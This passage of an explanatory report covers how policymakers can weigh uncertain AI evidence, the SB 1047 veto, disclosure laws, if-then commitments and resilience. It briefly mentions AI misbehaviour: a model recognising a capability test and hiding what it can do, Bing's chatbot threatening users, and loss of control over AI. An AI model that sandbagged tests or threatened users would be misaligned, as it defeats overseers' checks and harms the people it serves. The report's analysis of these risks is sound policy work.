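However, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, participants thought the figure was about as uncertain as before. A briefing therefore has to explain what a wide range means, for example that AI may have helped people a great deal or slightly hindered them.

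The result is encouraging for contested subjects, because people's opinions on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. It is weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because the participants were members of the public reading about present or past facts. A minister may react differently to a forecast that ranges from 0.01% to 10%.

### How officials use research

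In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants estimated how much an aid programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw hypothetical results, some better and some worse than they had expected, and gave a new estimate.

The participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show a result's margin of error, though this finding was weaker and often not statistically significant. Only 21% of the participants were policymakers, but the researchers had similar biases, so training in research doesn't seem to remove these biases. The policymakers also started out more confident than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

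In a separate online experiment, 877 participants offered more for a study with a 99% confidence interval than for an equally precise one with a 95% interval. They judged precision somewhat better when they saw the number of people studied. A minister may therefore learn more from "Nine of 153 people finished the main tasks" than from an interval.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether evidence changes what governments do. They invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Up to two years later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were using such letters. Attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use them. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitations raised adoption by roughly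 4 points.

Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news in their experiment with 764 municipal officials. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. An official who overlooks where researchers did a study may also overlook which AI model they tested, so a briefing should name the model.

These results carry over to AI less well than the findings about words. The aid officials were judging whether a programme worked, while officials dealing with AI often have to judge a harm that nobody has measured. The direction of any bias may also differ. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* reports that people who strongly believed in man-made climate change reacted more to unexpected bad news than to good. Someone already worried about AI might likewise react more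 to an alarming test result than to a reassuring one. The mayors learned about a cheap, simple policy with good evidence behind it, and few AI policies fit that description.

### Legislators and AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest experiment on AI, in which some 7,300 American state legislators received emails about AI in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave factual information, and a comparison group learned only about the organisation sending the email. The stories raised engagement by 30% over the comparison group, and the factual emails raised it by about as much.

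The experiment counted people as engaged if they clicked a link, or signed up for or attended an online seminar, so it measured interest rather than understanding. A briefing can reasonably open with a case, as long as the next sentence states how common such cases are, or that nobody knows.

Campaigners have also found that legislators will listen. ControlAI, which campaigns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it held 140 introductory briefings for British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. It says over 100 parliamentarians had supported its campaign by the end of that period. But there was no comparison group, and a legislator can sign a statement without understanding the evidence.

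Legislators may understand AI better if they use it, but using it is not enough. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports some critics' plausible view that politicians who don't use AI cannot grasp how fast it is changing. But in a poll answered by 40 state legislators, described in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), most used AI in their work, and confusion persisted about how to regulate it and who should do so.

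Experience with AI may do less than factual information to change people's views on its use in government. In an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, some had an AI "boss" that gave them tasks, and others had a human manager. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that this experience barely changed their views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information changed them significantly.

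The choice of facts can also change which policies people support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. An adviser who presents only one side could therefore sway a decision.

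### False balance and false consensus

Giving each side equal room to avoid one-sidedness can also mislead if the evidence for the two positions is unequal. This is called false balance. Suppose a committee hears one witness who says criminals use AI for fraud and another who says the problem is imaginary. Members may conclude that the question is open, despite documented cases from many unconnected victims.

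The opposite mistake, false consensus, is to present a disputed claim as settled. For example, Senator Hawley said that "experts" expect unemployment of 10–20%, but he was probably relying on one chief executive's forecast. People can also make this mistake with reassuring claims, for instance by saying that scientists have shown that AI does not help novices in a laboratory.

Both mistakes are easier to avoid when the briefing divides a subject into separate claims. On cyberattacks, for instance, it can state without qualification that attackers use AI, then report that nobody has established how much AI has added to the total damage. The space each side gets should depend on its evidence, not on how many people hold the view or how loudly they express it.

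When there is a real dispute, the briefing should state who disagrees, about what, and what would settle it. For example, economists disagree over whether AI explains the fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. Employers' records of why they did not hire could help settle this factual dispute. The briefing should mention that one critic of the AI explanation is Google's chief economist, but should not treat that affiliation as evidence that the criticism is wrong.

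Other disputes are about values, such as whether a chatbot should alert parents when a teenager mentions suicide. Researchers could find out how many alerts would be false alarms and whether teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot. But research can't settle how much privacy a 16-year-old should have, so a minister who asks for more of it on that question is only postponing the decision.

Disputes about facts can also become party disputes. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills often had support from both parties, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Agreement weakened as AI became linked to subjects the parties already fought over, and as proposals moved towards stronger rules. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part in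 the survey, so the case studies may be the better evidence. A briefing can help by keeping the evidence separate from the proposed remedy. Two legislators may agree that voice cloning enables fraud but disagree about whether banks should compensate the victims.

### One page for one claim

The format below puts a single claim on one page. The example is a claim about biology, with the grade it received earlier.

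| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "AI modestly helps novices with practical biology" |
| Grade | Shown in the laboratory; low confidence |
| Best evidence | A randomised trial of 153 novices with the AI models of mid-2025. The best estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 |
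| Who paid for it | Two funders, one of them an AI industry group. Neither had authority over the design |
| Strongest objection | Only nine people finished the main tasks, and five of them did not have AI |
| Date of grade | December 2026 |
| Expires | June 2027, or sooner if a trial of newer models is published |
| What would change the grade | A larger trial with current models, whichever way it came out |

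The adviser should write the objection in a form that the people who make it would recognise as their own, and ideally ask one of them to check it. The page contains no recommendation, because a minister who dislikes the proposed policy may start to doubt the evidence. The page also needs a companion note on how severe the harm could be, since the grade doesn't cover severity.

The experiments support parts of this format, such as giving the best estimate before the range and stating the number of participants, but they don't show that the whole page works. A ministry could test the page by giving it to half of a group of officials and an ordinary briefing to the other half, then asking both halves what they concluded and how sure they were.

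### Questions for a witness

A legislator at a hearing often has only a few minutes with each witness. These questions should produce most of what the page requires:

- Which AI systems do you mean, and what harm would they do to whom, by when?
- When you say "likely", what percentage do you have in mind?
- What is your best single piece of evidence, and who paid for it?
- Who outside your organisation has seen the data?
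- Which models did the researchers test, and what has changed since?
- Who disagrees with you, and what is their best argument?
- What result would change your mind?

The last two questions are especially useful because a witness cannot easily answer them with a prepared statement. A witness who can't think of any result that would change their mind may still be right, but the committee has learned that their confidence doesn't depend on the evidence. "I don't know" can be a good answer to the question about percentages. Members should ask the same questions of witnesses who reassure them and witnesses who alarm them.

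### Why a briefing needs an expiry date

Officials save briefings, forward them and copy sentences into new ones, often long after the evidence has changed. The date on the cover does little to show how old the evidence is. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but their paper did not appear in a journal until January 2026. A reader who saw only the publication date could easily mistake the answers for current opinion.

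Six months is a reasonable default for how long to treat claims about what AI can do as current. At the doubling rate the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in that time. A claim that AI cannot do something needs a shorter period, while a claim that a particular fraud took place can stay current for years.

A briefing may still be correct after its expiry date, but somebody has to check the claim before officials use it again. The briefing should name the person responsible for checking. If nobody has time, the minister should at least know how old the evidence is.

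## When should policymakers act before the evidence is conclusive?

People debating AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government needs before acting, though hardly any of them oppose using evidence. Some suspect that others ask for more evidence only to delay action. The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" became disputed in 2024, during a fight over a California bill.

### SB 1047 and a disputed phrase

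The bill, SB 1047, was meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most advanced AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off models under their direct control. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the main requirement was for a company that spent $100 million on a model to publish safety protocols of its own choosing and follow them.

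Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. On 24 September 2024, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, 17 academics published a statement on the wider dispute, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They defined neither phrase, so opponents of almost any bill could quote the statement.

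Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not explain what such an analysis would contain, or what result would have persuaded him to sign. His more specific objections had little to do with evidence of harm. He argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could miss smaller dangerous ones and give the public "a false sense of security".

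That December, the investor Martin Casado (2024) argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Fortune (2024) reports that Casado also admitted that he had a venture capitalist's bias and had been "driving the conversation" about SB 1047. The news site Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy had opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

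### The argument for rules that produce evidence

The most detailed reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025), argues that a government that demands too much evidence before acting may never get it, because developers hold much of it and have little reason to share it.

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside one from the congressional letter against SB 1047 and ask readers to guess who said what. The similar wording does not make the speakers equally wrong, because "there isn't enough evidence" is true of some claims and false of others. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) largely supports Casper and colleagues' argument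 but adds that the comparison with tobacco has limits, because some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their products.

They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they catch openly racist statements more often than subtle associations. Research on fairness reflects Western concerns and tends to neglect others, such as caste in India. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

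Companies also pay for much of the research. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. These ties make independent researchers hard to find, though they don't show that the money changed anyone's results. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 academics behind the September statement, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company ties that the statement did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but they don't make its argument wrong.

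The complaint about disclosure became less true in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published many of their agents' failures. But the Australian government still didn't learn of the Medicare breach for about three months.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a good reason to require disclosure now, because disclosure reduces the ignorance.

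They propose 15 goals for such rules:

| Purpose | What governments could do or require |
|---|---|
| Build expertise | Set up a government AI institute |
| Know which models exist | Register the most advanced models |
| Put the risks in writing | Document intended uses and basic facts, internal risk assessments, outside risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing power, and shutdown procedures |
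| Let others check | Publish redacted documents, let courts compare developers' documents, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents |
| Trace AI content | Label it |

More than half of these goals concern documents, because lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products. An engineer's worried email can make a company lose a lawsuit years later. If the law requires a written risk assessment, companies are no longer safer writing nothing down, and a court can compare one developer's precautions with its rivals'. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 goals as fully met by the European Union and one each by Britain and the United States, which both had an AI institute.

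The argument is weakest where Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", because they did not measure it. A disclosure requirement can also produce very little information, as happened with New York's layoff forms.

### What counts as evidence?

Newsom had asked three academics to report on how to regulate advanced AI, and their report appeared in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of both the report and the September statement. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three academics who led the report, had signed the statement. They now had to explain what kind of evidence they wanted.

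In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count observed harms, historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave as evidence. They write that medicine can often require randomised trials because its methods are mature, but that the science of testing AI is not mature. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. Harm from AI is harder to predict, because the prediction about the weapon rests on well-tested physics and no theory of how AI agents behave is nearly as reliable.

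The example from the energy industry is closer to AI. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Good evidence therefore existed before most of the harm occurred, but some of that evidence was inside the companies.

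In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend ways for governments to get such evidence sooner. They want developers to publish information about their safety practices and tests, and governments to collect reports of harm after a model's release. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers. Testers need it because they often have to get around a model's safeguards, which can break the developer's terms of use and get them banned or sued.

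Most of this is also on Casper and colleagues' list. The September statement had already suggested a registry of capable models and a system for reporting harm, but it called for more study of which companies to cover and how much they should disclose. Casper and colleagues found the statement's four milestones "unworkably vague" and wanted governments to legislate at once.

Both groups therefore support rules that produce evidence, and both accept that stricter rules need more justification. SB 1047 was hard to classify because it contained both types of rule. The requirement to publish a safety plan is a process rule that Casper and colleagues would want immediately, but liability for harm is a much larger commitment.

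### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is that weak evidence can support almost any rule. Nearly every imagined danger has an anecdote, a simulation or a worried expert to support it, so a government without a standard of proof may follow whoever makes the most frightening claims. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against.

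Governments can set different standards of evidence for different rules, demanding strong evidence for a ban and much less for a requirement to report incidents. Refusing to act is also a decision, and people who recommend it seldom have good evidence that it is safe.

Another objection is that early rules can entrench mistakes. SB 1047 identified dangerous models partly by how much developers spent on training them. Within months of the veto, developers were improving models substantially by letting them compute for longer while answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the same performance was becoming cheaper to achieve. Legislators would soon have had to revise the threshold. Casper and colleagues respond that spending and computing power may be the only workable measures until governments can assess risk directly. The California report recommends making thresholds easy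 to change.

A lack of rules can entrench mistakes too. The California report gives the example of the internet, whose designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day, yet many of the network's weaknesses remained after businesses and the public came online.

The report's estimate of the resulting damage is unreliable. It puts the annual damage to the United States at "millions of dollars" but consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. It is also hard to know whether stricter security rules in the 1970s would have prevented the damage or stopped the internet from growing.

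Critics can also object that the precedents were chosen with hindsight. We now know that cigarettes kill, so the people who asked for more evidence look foolish or dishonest. A fair sample would include false alarms, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Tobacco is also a poor example of acting on thin evidence, because the mistake was to ignore good evidence. Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first American warning label didn't appear until 1966.

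This objection is strong against anyone who uses the comparison with tobacco to justify a ban on some kinds of AI, but weaker against the California report, which says that AI companies do not necessarily share the tobacco industry's motives. The report draws a narrower lesson, that companies may know more about their products' risks than they publish. That would support disclosure even if the companies' files were reassuring.

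Waiting does not always bring agreement either, so a government that waits for experts to agree may wait indefinitely. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The laboratory trial of novices that summer did not settle the question. Two years after the veto, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, still reported disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

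### A break-even example

An official can sometimes decide without knowing exactly how likely a harm is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs 1 and would halve a loss of 100, where the unit could be a billion pounds. The measure saves 50 if the loss would otherwise have happened, so it is worth taking when

chance of the loss × 50 > 1,

which means when the chance is above 2%.

| Chance of the loss | Expected saving | Cost | Net gain |
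|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If credible estimates range from 0.5% to 5%, the break-even point lies inside the range, so the evidence alone does not settle whether to act. The official has to judge how plausible each end of the range is. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, the average is 2.75%, and acting now brings an average net gain of 0.375.

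Now suppose that a study costing 0.1 could reveal which figure is right. The government would act only if the answer were 5%, so it would have a 50% chance of gaining 1.5, for an average gain of 0.65 after the cost of the study. Waiting for the study is better than acting at once if the loss does not occur in the meantime and the measure is still available afterwards.

But sometimes waiting removes the option to act. If the measure is to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, and the developer publishes them during the study, the government will have given up 0.1 to learn about a danger it can no longer prevent. With these figures, waiting is better only if the measure has more than about a 63% chance of still being available.

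If the measure is reversible, the government has another choice. Suppose it can start now, pay 10% of the cost during the study, and stop if the chance turns out to be 0.5%.

| Choice | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act now and permanently | 0.375 |
| Study first, and the option stays open | 0.65 |
| Study first, and the option closes | −0.1 |
| Act now, study, and stop if the risk is low | 0.6 |

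A reversible measure does almost as well as waiting when waiting is safe, and far better when it isn't. Reversible measures therefore need less proof than permanent ones, because a government that turns out to be wrong loses only what it has spent so far.

Cheap measures need less proof for a similar reason. If the measure cost 0.1, the break-even chance would be 0.2%, which is below even the lowest estimate. If it cost 10, the break-even chance would be 20%, and none of the estimates would justify it. A measure that only produces evidence can also be worth paying for. In this example, a disclosure rule that revealed the true chance in time to act on it would be worth up to 0.375.

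The calculation is only as reliable as its other figures. If the measure cut the loss by 5% instead of 50%, the break-even chance would rise from 2% to 20%, and there is little good evidence about how well most AI safeguards work. The result is equally sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss were estimated at a million instead of 100, the break-even chance would fall to 0.0002%, and almost any worry would justify the measure.

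That calculation illustrates the critics' first objection. One response is to count the improbable harms of acting too, such as a rule delaying a cure for a common disease. When tiny probabilities of enormous harm dominate both sides, the calculation is no longer much help, and officials have good reason to start with measures that are cheap and easy to undo.

Rules that look reversible may not be, since agencies hire staff to enforce them and companies build products around them. An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence again, but companies may not spend much on complying with a rule they expect to expire.

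### Disclosure laws

Legislators have since passed several laws of the kind both groups wanted. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These requirements took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, so anyone relying on either law should check its current status.

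In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. The Act also bans some uses of AI.

Disclosure laws are fairly cheap and easy to amend, so policymakers can justify them without a high estimate of the risk. But the laws produce useful evidence only if somebody checks companies' reports and can compare them with one another.

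### Commitments that a test result triggers

Another approach is to decide now what to do if particular evidence appears. Transformer describes these "if-then commitments", which require certain protections if a model has a certain capability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer could release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

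People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule. Those who think the capability will never appear expect the rule to cost little more than the testing, and those who expect it next year get the protections in time. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a very similar "blueprint" matching possible conditions to policy responses.

Agreeing in advance also saves time. Transformer suggests that legislation could take 24 months after a model crosses a threshold, and AI will probably have improved a great deal by then.

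This approach fails, however, if a model recognises the test and hides what it can do, because the protections then never take effect. Companies can also change thresholds they set voluntarily, as Anthropic has. Transformer favoured laws that make companies write and keep such commitments without dictating the details, and described SB 1047 as a law of this kind. That is a reasonable compromise while regulators know less than developers, but it lets a developer choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach.

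### Preparing without a forecast

A third approach is to make society more resilient, which relies less on predicting what AI will do. The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from Mila, advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. An article describing the guide, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, appeared on the OECD's website in December 2026, but gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.

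A hospital worried about AI-assisted attacks could reduce its vulnerabilities by replacing computers that no longer get security fixes. Keeping patient records on a separate network, with backups, would limit the damage from a successful attack. To stay adaptable, it could avoid a ten-year contract with one security supplier. All of this would also help against criminals who don't use AI.

Resilience has become popular with governments and companies. Britain's AI minister wants countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for both resilience and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft sells AI, so its support for compulsory tests is more surprising than its support for resilience, though tests that apply only to the most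 advanced models may burden its rivals more than Microsoft.

Officials who choose resilience still have to think about probabilities, because no government can afford to protect everything. A health ministry with money for either new computers or a stockpile of protective masks has to judge whether a cyberattack or a pandemic is more likely, and which would do more damage. Resilience also shifts much of the cost from AI developers to hospitals, banks and taxpayers. It helps less with harms that people could not contain once they had begun, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. To reduce the risk of those harms, a government has to act on the developers beforehand.
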